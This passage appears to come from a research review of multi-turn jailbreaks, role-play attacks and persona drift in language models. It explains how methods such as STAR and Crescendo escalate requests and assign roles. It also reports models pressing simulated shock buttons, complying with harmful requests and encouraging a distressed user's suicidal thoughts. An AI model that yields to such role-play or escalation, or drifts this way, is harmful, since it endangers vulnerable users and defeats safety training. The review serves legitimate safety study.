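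The shutdown threat made almost no difference, with 406 final shocks against 394 without it. Unlike the points penalty in DAN 5.0, which was present from the start, this threat came only as the fifth insistence. Runs that ended before the fifth insistence were the same in both conditions, so this is a weak test.

Pihlakas and Dagohoy wonder whether MiniMax had special training against shutdown threats, because it stopped sooner in the conditions that included one. The only run in which it reached the last button doesn't support this. The experimenter never insisted during that run, so a threat at the fifth insistence could not have changed the outcome.

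### Refusals lost through format errors

The software didn't count some refusals. If a reply lacked a recognisable action word, the software dropped it from the history and asked again, ending the run only after ten such replies to the same request. It dropped 33% to 62% of gpt-oss-120b's replies and 32% to 48% of gpt-oss-20B's, depending on the condition. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of these replies were refusals, but they haven't checked.

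Suppose a model answers a request with a badly formatted refusal 80% of the time and a well-formatted press 20% of the time. Over ten attempts, it will press at least once with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, so it would appear to obey most of the time even though it usually refuses.

The software could add to the error by misreading unclear replies. If a reply didn't begin with an expected word, the software searched the text for "pressed" before it searched for a refusal, so it would count a sentence such as "this button should not be pressed" as a press.

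The gpt-oss figures may be much too high for these reasons, but these reasons don't apply to Gemma and LFM2, which made almost no format errors. Agent software outside the laboratory also retries replies it can't parse, so lost refusals are a practical problem as well as a measurement flaw.

### Absolute and relative limits

An invented example shows why small steps could defeat a model that refuses every severe request made outright. Let $n_t$ be the button requested at step $t$, with $n_0 = 0$, and take two simple rules:

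$$\text{absolute: refuse if } n_t > 5 \qquad\qquad \text{relative: refuse if } n_t - n_{t-1} > 2$$

The experimenter asks for the buttons in order. The absolute rule allows buttons 1 to 5 and stops at 6. The relative rule allows all 12, because each request is only one level above the last and so the difference never exceeds two.

If the experimenter starts with button 12, a model refuses under either rule. Both rules would therefore get a perfect score on a safety test made up of single severe requests, and only a series of gradually more severe requests would show the difference between them.

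The relative rule also depends on memory. If the software hides the earlier presses, every request looks like a jump from zero, and the rule stops at button 3. The absolute rule still stops at 6. Pihlakas and Dagohoy propose a similar test as their next experiment, removing the record of past actions to see whether compliance falls. However, a relative rule would also stop at 6 if it refused anything more than four levels above the *first* request.

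Real models follow neither rule exactly, and the harm in the experiment rises less evenly than the button numbers. The learner's first plea to stop, after button 9, is a bigger change than most, and Qwen2.5-7B seems to have responded to it. In four of the eight conditions, the model never refused before button 10, and its first refusals in those conditions came at about button 10.1 on average. This fits an absolute limit on harm, but also a relative limit that the plea exceeded.

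### Obedience, repetition or role

Pihlakas and Dagohoy favour a version of the continuation explanation that they call token-level pattern continuation, in which a long run of presses makes another press likely, whatever the word now means for the learner. This would explain the effect of removing comments and perhaps that of forced presses. But it can't be the full explanation, because the learner's plea made a difference, which it should not have done if Qwen had simply been repeating itself.

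The paper's title suggests obedience to authority instead. The experimenter's insistence may well have worked on some models. In at least one run, gpt-oss-20B refused to press the first button but later pressed the last, although its lost replies make that hard to interpret. Gemma is a poor example of yielding to pressure, because in three conditions it gave the final shock in all 90 runs without the experimenter having to insist. It did what it was asked, as developers train chat models to do.

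The experiment cannot measure the effect of authority because it has no condition in which someone without authority makes the same request. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* varies the cues in its prompts across more than ten million simulated clinical decisions. Models made harmful decisions in 11.7% of cases overall. Harmful compliance was highest when prompts invoked authority or took responsibility off the model, and lowest with control prompts. The differences were consistent but small, which suggests that authority slightly strengthens a general tendency to follow instructions.

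A third possibility is that the model is playing its part. The software writes the teacher's opening lines under the assistant's label, so the role-play has already started when the model first replies. Campedelli and colleagues (2024) put models into the hierarchy of the Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. Pihlakas and Dagohoy report that antisocial conduct emerged in that study even when the prompts gave no one a nasty personality. This supports the idea that roles contribute, but it doesn't show whether the punishing role matters in the shock experiment. Testing that would require keeping the buttons and requests the same while changing the model's assigned role.

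Psychologists still disagree about why people obey in such experiments. Milgram thought that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they act as its instruments. *Shock Treatment* argues against this, partly because Nazi perpetrators believed in what they were doing and showed initiative. On that view, people who obey are committed followers of a cause. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* objects that in Milgram's most cited variant, experts judged participants to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet 62.5% obeyed to the end. After sixty years, the count of final shocks hasn't settled why people gave them, so a similar count is unlikely to settle why models obey.

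Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, varied the authority itself. Groups of five agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, discussed a scenario in which an automated system made harsher demands over 15 turns, ending with the expulsion of one member into freezing weather. Some groups had an open leader, some a hidden coordinator and some neither. The main outcome was a "dissociation index":

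$$DI = z(\text{private writing}) + z(\text{protective words}) - z(\text{sexual words})$$

Each $z$ is a score relative to the average of all runs. Among groups with extensive ethical instructions, the index was almost one standard deviation higher under a hidden coordinator than under an open leader. But the index is based on keyword counts and the share of private writing, and doesn't measure whether the group did what the system demanded. Every group also faced the same rising demands, so the study can't show what effect the escalation had.

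### A famous scenario and an imaginary victim

Milgram's experiment appears in many textbooks, so models' training data almost certainly includes descriptions of it. A model could press the buttons because participants in those descriptions usually do, or refuse because the usual moral is that they should have refused. The wide differences between models suggest that familiarity with the experiment doesn't affect them all in the same way.

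Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), tried to reduce this problem. They first had a language model simulate Milgram's participants, and it reproduced the broad pattern of obedience. They then wrote a new scenario with the same schedule of punishments, in which the participant submerges the victim, a driver, in water. Pihlakas and Dagohoy could use the same approach, since their version keeps the memory test and the electric shocks. The 2022 study, however, was meant to test whether a model can predict what people would do, and the model it used for the Milgram simulation, text-davinci-002, predates modern safety training.

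The victim is also imaginary. The model only writes a harmless word, so a press is not a jailbreak in the way that usable weapon instructions would be. A model might press more readily because it treats the scene as fiction, but it might also press less readily. The Romanian news article *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 controlled a virtual armed robot. In one scenario, it shot an attacker in seven of ten runs, but in only one of ten when the researchers told it the events were simulated. Perhaps the announcement made the scene look like a safety test. Ten runs per version are too few to conclude much more.

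Commercial models may behave differently from open-weight ones. Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa and his colleagues ran a digital Milgram experiment on two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the open model Kimi. He told CTech (*The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*) that 79% of 80 runs went to 450 volts. When asked afterwards, the models rated higher voltages as less moral than lower ones. Recognising that an act is wrong and refusing to do it therefore seem to be separate abilities, at least in this set-up.

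The way the researchers handled one kind of refusal probably raised the 79% figure. If a model refused by saying it was an AI, they told it to imagine that it was human. Assigning a persona to override a refusal is close to the jailbreak pattern itself.

Kimi is the only model family in both experiments. If Ben-Zion's runs were split evenly among the four systems, Kimi must have gone to 450 volts in at least three of its 20 runs, even if the other three systems did so every time. In Pihlakas and Dagohoy's experiment, Kimi-K2.5 never gave the final shock in 240 runs. The two groups may have used different versions of Kimi, but the instruction to imagine being human could also explain the difference.

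## A controlled test of assigned roles and accumulated history

In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a multi-turn role-play jailbreak, measured how often it worked, and then reran it with one part removed each time. The removed parts included the assigned role and the dialogue history. This let them test what the role contributed, which the shock experiment couldn't show because it never varied the model's role.

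STAR (State-oriented Role-playing framework) treats a conversation as a path through hidden states of the model, with each reply moving it to a new state. The model refuses in some states and complies in others. Nobody can observe these states directly, so the researchers changed only the text of the conversation to test whether the history causes a model to comply or merely accompanies compliance.

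### Design and success rates

STAR rewords a harmful request, assigns a role that suits the request's subject, and continues in that role for up to seven turns. A second language model writes the user's messages and adapts them to the replies. GPT-4o scores every reply from 1 to 5, and an attack succeeds only if a reply scores 5, which means the model did everything the original request asked. GPT-4o was also one of the five targets, so it judged its own replies in those runs.

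The table gives success rates on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Of the three rival methods, X-Teaming uses several models to plan the attack together, ActorAttack relies on personas, and Crescendo escalates without assigning a role.

| Model | STAR | X-Teaming | ActorAttack | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 94.3% | 84.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 67.9% | 66.5% | 50.0% |
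| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.1% | not given |
| Llama-3-8B | 89.0% | 85.5% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 85.5% | 84.9% | 85.0% | 62.0% |

STAR beats X-Teaming by about four requests out of 50 on Gemini and by less than one on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Most of the X-Teaming figures also come from an earlier paper. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of multi-turn attacks changes substantially when all of them get the same number of turns and retries and the same judge, so the order of the columns is weak evidence of which attacks are stronger.

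All five targets belong to the 2024 generation of models, so the rates are not evidence about current ones. They also don't show that the conversation caused the attacks to succeed. In the same comparison, CodeAttack, which hides a request inside computer code in a single message, succeeded on GPT-4o 70.5% of the time, much more often than Crescendo.

### Removing one part at a time

The first evidence about causes comes from ablations, which are reruns with one component missing. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran them on Llama-3-8B using JailbreakBench, another set of 100 harmful requests, on which the complete method succeeded 94% of the time.

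| Part removed | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|
| Dialogue history | 25.5% |
| Retries after a setback | 19.7% |
| Assigned role | 17.8% |
| Control over the pace of follow-up questions | 14.7% |
| Rewording of the request | 11.6% |

If these drops are in percentage points, the attack still succeeded on about 76% of requests without the role and 69% without the history. If they are relative, the figures are 77% and 70%. Either way, the drops are too large to be chance, so the role and the history each contributed. The two drops differ by about eight requests in 100, which is too little to show that history matters more than the role.

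STAR still worked on more than two-thirds of requests with no history, so Li, Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that the collapse "fundamentally relies" on conditioning that accumulates across turns. Without history, STAR is a series of separate single messages, and seven independent attempts with a 15% chance of success each would give an overall rate of about 68%.

The drop when the role is removed is also hard to interpret, because a STAR role supplies both a professional identity and an apparently legitimate reason for the request. A version that kept the reason but dropped the character would show whether the model responds to playing someone or just to being given an excuse. The earlier persona studies didn't separate the two either.

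A STAR role also differs in kind from the authority, the follower or the punisher. The 17.8% is therefore evidence that *some* assigned roles weaken refusals in a small model, but it can't be applied to a scene built on obedience.

The result for retries has a similar problem. The researchers attribute the 19.7% fall without retries to refusals staying in the history, where the model read them again on later turns. But removing retries also gives the attacker fewer attempts, which could explain some of the fall.

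The attacker's skill seems to matter less than any of these parts. Replacing the model that writes the user's messages with one about a quarter of its size lowered the success rate on Llama-3-8B by one to six percentage points.

### Changing the history behind a fixed request

A second set of experiments better isolates the effect of the history. Li, Zhang and colleagues took finished conversations, kept the final request unchanged, and altered what came before it.

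Putting the earlier scenes in random order substantially reduced compliance, even though the model read the same material. Cutting each scene to half its length or less also reduced compliance, as did discarding the early scenes. Keeping the last two scenes was less effective than keeping only the last one, whereas two should have been more effective if every turn weakened the model's resistance a little. The researchers suggest that the middle of a conversation acts as noise once its beginning is gone.

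They take these results to show that compliance depends on the path through the conversation, not only on its content. That may well be right, but shuffling a story also makes it harder to follow. A confused model may give a vague or incomplete answer, which the judge would score lower even if the model had refused nothing. Shuffling harmless conversations in the same way and measuring how much the quality of the final answer falls would show the size of this effect.

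The tests with refusals are more convincing because an inserted refusal leaves the rest of the conversation readable. A refusal reduced compliance in every position tested, most of all when it came late or replaced the opening scene. This supports the idea that a model continues the pattern of its own earlier replies, which in this case favours safety.

Refusals do not always have this effect. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested nine commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all much newer than STAR's targets. In the door-in-the-face technique, the reverse of foot-in-the-door, the user asks for too much, gets refused, and then asks for less. Jordan's smaller request was for a mildly negative opinion, such as which institution of some type deserves a particular criticism. The larger request was for a full ranking of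 those institutions, declared objectively correct, with insults for anyone who disagreed.

Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller request 29.3% of the time when it came first and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one. Three other Anthropic models also answered it more often after refusing. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered it less often, by 15.5 to 23 percentage points, and the rates for the remaining two models hardly changed.

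Jordan attributes the pattern to models staying consistent with their previous turn, so the result depends on how much the refusal ruled out. If a model objected only to the insults and the claim of objectivity, answering a plain request for an opinion doesn't contradict its refusal. This would reconcile the two studies fairly well, because in an escalating conversation the later request is at least as severe as the refused one, so the earlier refusal covers it. Most of Jordan's requests were also nearly harmless. When the same design used requests that the models had refused in public safety tests, no model became significantly more willing, and Opus 5 became less willing.

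The foot-in-the-door experiments left open whether friendly conversation alone makes a model more compliant. In a control condition in the same study, Jordan had each model answer a harmless factual question on the same topic before the small request. All nine models then complied less often than when the request came first, by between 3.7 and 34.5 points. *ALTSTEER* (2026) ran a similar test with openly harmful requests, using a detector that responds when a model's activations resemble those of a refusal. The detector responded to 93.0% of harmful requests on their own and 89.5% when a harmless exchange on a related subject came first. One exchange is a short history, but neither result suggests that cooperation in general weakens refusals. The history probably has to lead towards the harmful request.

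### The refusal direction over three turns

Li, Zhang and colleagues also measured Llama-3-8B's activations along the refusal direction, where a higher reading means a closer resemblance to requests that the model refuses. In the model's final layer, the readings were:

| Input | Reading on the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| The harmful request, asked directly | 2.35 |
| STAR, turn 1 | 0.13 |
| STAR, turn 2 | 0.08 |
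| STAR, turn 3 | −0.0081 |

The share of the whole fall that happened at the first turn is

$$\frac{2.35 - 0.13}{2.35 - (-0.0081)} \approx 0.94$$

or about 94%. The researchers take this as an abrupt shift caused by the role, followed by small movements that keep the model compliant. Purely gradual erosion would have produced a more even decline, so the readings do count against it.

They are weaker evidence that the *role* caused the shift, because the user's wording also changed at the first turn. STAR had already replaced the direct request with a milder version, which should give a lower reading even without a role. Measuring the reworded request without the role, and the original request with it, would separate the effects of role and wording, and both tests would be simple to run.

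The later readings may also be close to a floor. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that harmless technical discussions and creative writing give low readings, so they propose that a detector combine this signal with a second one. If 0.13 is already typical of harmless text, the reading had little room to fall and would not show any erosion that continued after the first turn. Comparing it with readings from an ordinary conversation of the same length would settle this. The comparison matters because *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) found that harmless conversations also drift internally, and that simply adding up the drift confuses them with attacks.

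In the STAR study, conversations produced by X-Teaming and ActorAttack kept clearly positive readings on the refusal direction, yet X-Teaming succeeded 85.5% of the time on this same model, against 89.0% for STAR. An attack can apparently work almost as well while suppressing the refusal direction much less, so a low reading can't fully explain why STAR succeeds.

The researchers offer two more signs of an abrupt shift. A two-dimensional map of the model's activations shows one large jump and then short steps. They made the map with t-SNE, which keeps similar points together but doesn't preserve long distances, so the length of the jump isn't reliable. They also found that the names of the assigned characters coincided with sharp peaks in a statistical measure linking the activations to later compliance. They suggest that a name acts as an anchor for the role, but the evidence is a correlation.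 Testing the idea would require names without roles and roles without names.

All of these measurements come from one model with eight billion parameters. Larger models may handle roles differently, and outsiders can't inspect the activations of closed models such as GPT-4o.

### Abrupt shift or gradual erosion

Experiments on single messages show that a role can weaken refusals immediately, without any earlier conversation. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of harmful requests sent without a role, but at most 10.4% of those embedded in role-play. For most of the models, the comparison also removed a system prompt, which may account for part of the difference.

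The same study compared activations at the end of the harmful request and at the point where the reply begins. For requests that the models refused normally but answered under role-play, activations at the end of the request still resembled those for the plain harmful request, with a similarity of 0.75 to 0.80. Where the reply begins, the similarity was only 0.09 to 0.14, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 when the model refused despite the role-play. The model seems to detect the harm in the request, but much less of that signal is present when it starts to answer. Zhao and colleagues drew a similar distinction between detecting harm and refusing it.

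*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) directly altered activations, a model's internal numbers. Pushing a Llama model towards a compliant persona cut its refusals from 97.4% to 1.6%. Removing the persona's direction at one of the later layers restored them to 96.8%, while removing a random direction changed nothing. Here the persona clearly caused the loss of refusals, but altering activations is a cleaner and probably stronger intervention than typing a role into a chat.

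A role also keeps influencing the model as it writes. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) strengthened the refusal signal in models under a role-play attack. The models began to refuse but then often returned to the harmful answer, because they picked up the character again from the conversation as they generated each word.

An assigned role can produce a sudden shift, but does a sudden shift require one? *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) studied Crescendo, which assigns no role. It tested the same Llama-3-8B model and a version hardened with circuit breakers, a kind of training that disrupts a model's activations when it begins to produce harmful text. In earlier tests, circuit breakers had reduced the average success rate of various single-message attacks to 3.8%. Automated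 Crescendo attacks still succeeded against the hardened model 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% against the original.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's activations from single exchanges, some harmful and some harmless. It labelled more than 99% of new examples correctly. They then took five successful Crescendo conversations and kept the final, harmful reply the same while varying how many of the preceding turns they gave the model. The classifier labelled a smaller share of the reply harmful as they included more turns. In most cases, the share dropped sharply when they went from one turn to two.

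This sharp drop resembles STAR's fall at the first turn, but it comes at the other end of the conversation. STAR's readings follow the conversation forward from its opening, while Bullwinkel and colleagues worked backward from the end, so the turn responsible for their drop is the one just before the final request. Both studies found that a small amount of context can produce most of the change, but they don't agree that the opening produces it. Since Crescendo assigns no role, a role can't be necessary for a sharp change.

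They acknowledge that their classifier learned from single exchanges, so it may be reacting to some other difference between long and short conversations. However, when they replaced the conversation with a direct harmful request, the classifier labelled much more of the same reply as harmful.

The dispute is partly about scale. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest a Bayesian reading, in which safety training gives the model a strong initial expectation that it should refuse and each turn is evidence against it. (They don't claim that models actually calculate this.) If $p_t$ is the probability of complying at turn $t$ and $e_i$ is the weight of the evidence from turn $i$, then

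$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \sum_{i=1}^{t} e_i$$

Suppose the left-hand side starts at −4 and every turn adds 2. The probability of complying then goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Although each turn adds the same amount, anyone watching the replies would see the model refuse twice and then suddenly comply. A sudden change in behaviour is therefore compatible with a gradual change inside the model, and only internal measurements, with suitable controls, can show whether the underlying change was gradual or sudden.

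Longer conversations give some further evidence for an early effect. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues assigned fictional characters to seven models and held harmless conversations of more than 100 rounds with them. At ten points they inserted test questions, some unsafe. At the start, the models answered unsafe questions more often in character than without a character. As the conversations went on, the models in character refused more and behaved more like those without a character. The character also faded, especially when the user asked for help with ordinary tasks.

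A role's effect can therefore be strongest at the start and wear off if nothing reinforces it. STAR keeps its role active and steers every turn towards the harmful request, which may be why compliance lasts. The result also rules out a simple version of the erosion view, in which any long conversation in character weakens refusals.

Models that yield to social pressure show similar timing. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) had users push a particular answer up to three times. Of the 2,453 cases in which a model had adopted the answer by the end, 84.0% began after the first push. But the pushes didn't become more severe, so the later ones gave a model little new reason to change its answer. With an escalating attack, more of the successes might come later. In *SafeMT* (2025), a test of models that accept images as well as text, harmful replies increased with the number of turns, and the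 increase was already marked between one turn and two.

### Switching between roles

There appears to be no published experiment that switches a model's role between turns and compares the result with a fixed role. STAR and the shock experiment each keep one role throughout, and the single-message studies have no second turn in which to change the role.

Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the labels by putting the entire earlier conversation into a single user message, and the classifier's results were nearly identical. This suggests that for these two small models, who had written the text made almost no difference. The finding weakens the argument that alternation works by putting orders into the history under the assistant's label.

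The content of the earlier replies mattered more, though not consistently. When the researchers prevented the model from using its own earlier replies, the share of the final reply labelled harmful rose clearly in some of the five conversations and only a little in others. Any effect of alternation may therefore come from the severe material that the authority's turns add to the history, which a user could also have written.

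STAR's results suggest opposite predictions about changing roles partway through. If introducing a character causes an abrupt shift, each new character might cause another. But shuffling the scenes reduced compliance, and changing roles could disrupt the story in the same way.

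## Models that leave the assistant persona during long conversations

A model can move away from its default assistant persona even when nobody asks it to play a character. Researchers call this persona drift. Attackers can cause it deliberately, but it also happens in conversations where the user wants nothing harmful.

Early work studied personas that developers wrote into the system prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that in 2024 Li, Liu and colleagues had LLaMA-2-70B talk to itself and found significant drift within eight rounds. Li, Liu and colleagues attributed the drift to "attention decay", in which the model gives less weight to the system prompt as the conversation grows.

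Attention decay can't easily explain drift from the default persona, because that persona comes from training and doesn't need a prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of drift by examining the models' internals.

### Locating the assistant in a model's activations

Lu and colleagues used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and collected 1,200 replies per role by combining five system prompts with 240 questions. A judge model filtered out replies in which the model hadn't taken on the role. They then averaged the activations over the remaining replies for each role, and did the same for replies in which the model behaved normally.

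Next they looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end and professional roles such as consultant and reviewer were at the other. The default assistant was almost at the professional end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as

$$\mathbf{v} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{assistant}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{roles}}$$

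where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average for normal replies and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average across the roles that the model fully adopted. Researchers find the refusal direction by a similar subtraction. To measure how assistant-like a reply is, they project its activations onto the axis. A high projection means that the model is close to its default persona.

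When Lu and colleagues pushed activations away from the assistant end of the axis, the models more readily claimed to be someone else, and Qwen invented birthplaces and years of work experience. Pushing further often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing towards the assistant end significantly reduced harmful replies to persona jailbreaks, usually because the model redirected to a harmless answer rather than refusing.

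The axis probably isn't the only direction that would work. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis and uses it only as a measuring scale, without claiming that it is the model's unique representation of the assistant.

### Which conversations drift

Lu and colleagues tracked drift turn by turn in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. Other language models played the user in 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long. At each turn, the researchers averaged the activations over the model's reply and projected the result onto the axis.

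Coding conversations and most writing conversations stayed near the assistant end, while therapy-like and philosophical ones drifted much further away. This pattern held for all three models and for each of the three models that played the user, though the details varied. Llama drifted most in philosophical discussions. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, probably because the users wanted a particular creative voice.

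Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept the models in the assistant persona. Projections were lowest after messages that disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model about its inner experience, or asked for writing in a specific voice.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest user message and less on the model's previous position. The content of that message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved since its previous reply. However, they didn't include the previous position as a predictor, so they never compared the two influences directly. A message's content also indicates what kind of conversation it belongs to, which could account for much of the 53 to 77%.

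*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a study with a persistent attacker, suggests that conversation history matters more. It followed conversations to a depth of 101 and found that safety began to fall at a depth of about three or four and didn't recover when the user's later messages looked safer. The paper cautions that a message can look safe and still pursue a harmful goal indirectly. The two findings may be compatible, since a model could return to an assistant's tone and still continue a harmful task.

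### Three sources of drift

Lu and colleagues describe three sources of drift: a single jailbreak prompt, slow escalation by the user, and the content of the conversation itself. They don't assign each case study to a source, but the cases illustrate all three fairly well.

In the jailbreak case, the user's first message cast Qwen as an information broker who helps with insider trading. The projection was low from the start, much as STAR's readings on the refusal direction fell at the first turn. But the user's later requests for ordinary explanations gradually moved Qwen back towards the assistant persona. Qwen had consistently answered earlier unethical questions, but in half of the reruns it refused a later one about a fake passport. The character faded when the conversation stopped reinforcing it, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues also found in their much longer conversations.

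Slow escalation is clearest in a conversation about AI consciousness. The simulated user became convinced that they were discovering something about Qwen's mind, and objected whenever Qwen hedged. Qwen's answers were cautious at first, but by the time the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen was telling the user that they were "touching the edges of something real". The conversation has the same structure as an escalating jailbreak, although the user wasn't seeking forbidden instructions.

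The third source of drift involves no pressure. In one conversation, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama. Llama replied carefully at first, later claimed to have a special relationship with the user, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts instead of recognising an emergency. Its projection fell slowly over the conversation. This drift is particularly worrying because it can harm people who never tried to get an unsafe answer.

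These cases show what can happen but not how often, because a person or another model was imitating the kind of user likely to cause trouble. Some evidence comes from real users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined user-submitted conversations and found many poor responses to suicidal or violent thoughts, though the chatbots also often discouraged users from acting on them. *DelusionEval* (2026) built tests from real conversations and found that contemporary chatbots still behave in ways typical of delusional spirals, in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs.

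Other studies suggest that harm can build up through replies that each look harmless. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), which used simulated patients, describes a risk that prolonged empathy and comfort can make a user dependent, even without one obvious violation. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language increased over repeated turns and that intervening during the conversation could reduce it.

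### How drift relates to harmful replies

To measure the link between persona and harm, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions to create 2,750 opening exchanges, then paired every opening with each of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful. The correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation in harmful replies.

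Models close to the assistant persona very rarely gave harmful answers. When models were far from it, the outcome depended on the character they played. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant persona, but models playing the demon gave more harmful replies. Leaving the assistant persona therefore seems to make harmful replies possible without making them likely in every case.

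This experiment used assigned roles and only two turns. It supports the view that personas can weaken refusals, but it doesn't measure how often a model that drifts naturally over fifteen turns becomes harmful. The evidence for harm after natural drift comes from the case studies.

### Activation capping

If drift makes harmful replies more likely, preventing it might make a model safer. Lu and colleagues tried this with activation capping, which changes the model's activations while it writes:

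$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\cdot\min(\langle \mathbf{h},\mathbf{v}\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations at one layer, $\mathbf{v}$ is the Assistant Axis, $\langle \mathbf{h},\mathbf{v}\rangle$ is the projection of $\mathbf{h}$ onto $\mathbf{v}$, and the "cap" $\tau$ is the minimum projection allowed. If the projection is above $\tau$, nothing changes. If it is below $\tau$, the formula adds enough of $\mathbf{v}$ to raise it to $\tau$, provided $\mathbf{v}$ has length 1.

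Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let $\mathbf{v} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\tau = 3$. If the model's activations are $\mathbf{h} = (1, 0.5)$, the projection is

$$1 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1$$

which is 2 below the floor. The formula adds $2\mathbf{v} = (1.2, 1.6)$, giving $(2.2, 2.1)$, and the new projection is $2.2 \times 0.6 + 2.1 \times 0.8 = 3$. Only the part of the activations along the axis has changed. Activations of $(4, 3)$ have a projection of 4.8, so capping would leave them alone.

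Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama, applying it at eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Capping reduced harmful replies to 1,100 persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, gives the reduction as "roughly 50%" in its summary. Performance didn't suffer on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

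The 60% reduction is relative, so many attacks still worked. Without intervention, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time across the three models in the study, and cutting those rates by 60% would leave 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and floors and reported the best ones, apparently on the same tests they used to choose them, so the result could be somewhat worse on new attacks.

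They also replayed the case studies with capping switched on, using the user messages from the original conversations. Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion, and Llama responded to signs of serious distress by suggesting that the user seek contact with other people. Because the user messages were fixed, these replays don't show how a user would have responded to the better replies.

### What capping requires and what it may cost

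Capping requires access to a model's internals, so the developer of a closed model could use it, but a company that only accesses the model through an online interface could not. Anyone can apply it to an open-weight model, though someone running their own copy could just as easily switch it off. Lu and colleagues didn't test capping on frontier models or on models that reason before they answer, and they disabled Qwen's reasoning mode.

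The effect on legitimate role-play is unknown, because none of the four capability tests measures how well the model writes fiction or stays in character. There are reasons to expect some harm. Anthropic reports that pushing activations towards the assistant end made models more resistant to role-play prompts. *Many Are My Names* adds that models may distinguish the assistant from a role-played persona partly with the same mechanisms they use to distinguish the assistant from a story.

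Capping also doesn't distinguish good characters from bad ones. The angel and the demon are about equally far from the assistant, so the same floor would pull both back by about the same amount. Capped Qwen still accepted the role of the insider-trading broker while declining to help with crimes, which is encouraging, but that is a single case. A proper test would compare harmless stories written with and without capping, including some with convincing villains.

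Capping may also intervene more often than Anthropic's description of it as "light-touch" suggests. Lu and colleagues set the floor at about the default assistant's average projection, so unless the distribution is very lopsided, a large share of ordinary assistant replies would fall below it and be corrected. The unchanged test scores suggest that these small corrections do little harm to general ability, but they could still make the model's writing more uniform.

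### Drift in long coding sessions

In Lu and colleagues' study, the model's persona barely drifted during coding conversations, but Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found changes in persona during real coding work. They collected 57 long sessions of developers working with AI agents. At various points they copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy. They compared the answers with those the model gave after meaningless filler text of the same length.

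A model's replies typically changed from disclaiming preferences to choosing Python. On one long session, 17 of 23 models lost at least 0.30 points on a 0-to-3 scale of how assistant-like they sounded. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 lost 1.20 points across several sessions, while GPT-6 hardly changed.

The drift was already present at the first measurement in each session and declined slightly afterwards, and text from an unrelated session produced about the same shift. This looks more like a change of tone triggered by a certain kind of text than a gradual weakening of the persona. The measured size of the drift also depends heavily on the judge model. When Ding and colleagues combined five judge models on the full set of sessions, the average shift was only 0.037 points. Choosing Python is also harmless, so these results are weak evidence about refusals.

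Ding and colleagues also tested the Assistant Axis by pushing Qwen's activations back towards the assistant end after the model had drifted. The projection recovered, but the model's answers sounded slightly less like an assistant's. A model's position on the axis therefore doesn't always match its visible behaviour. The experiment changed only one layer, so it didn't test capping, which Lu and colleagues had found necessary to apply to several layers at once.

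### Attractor states

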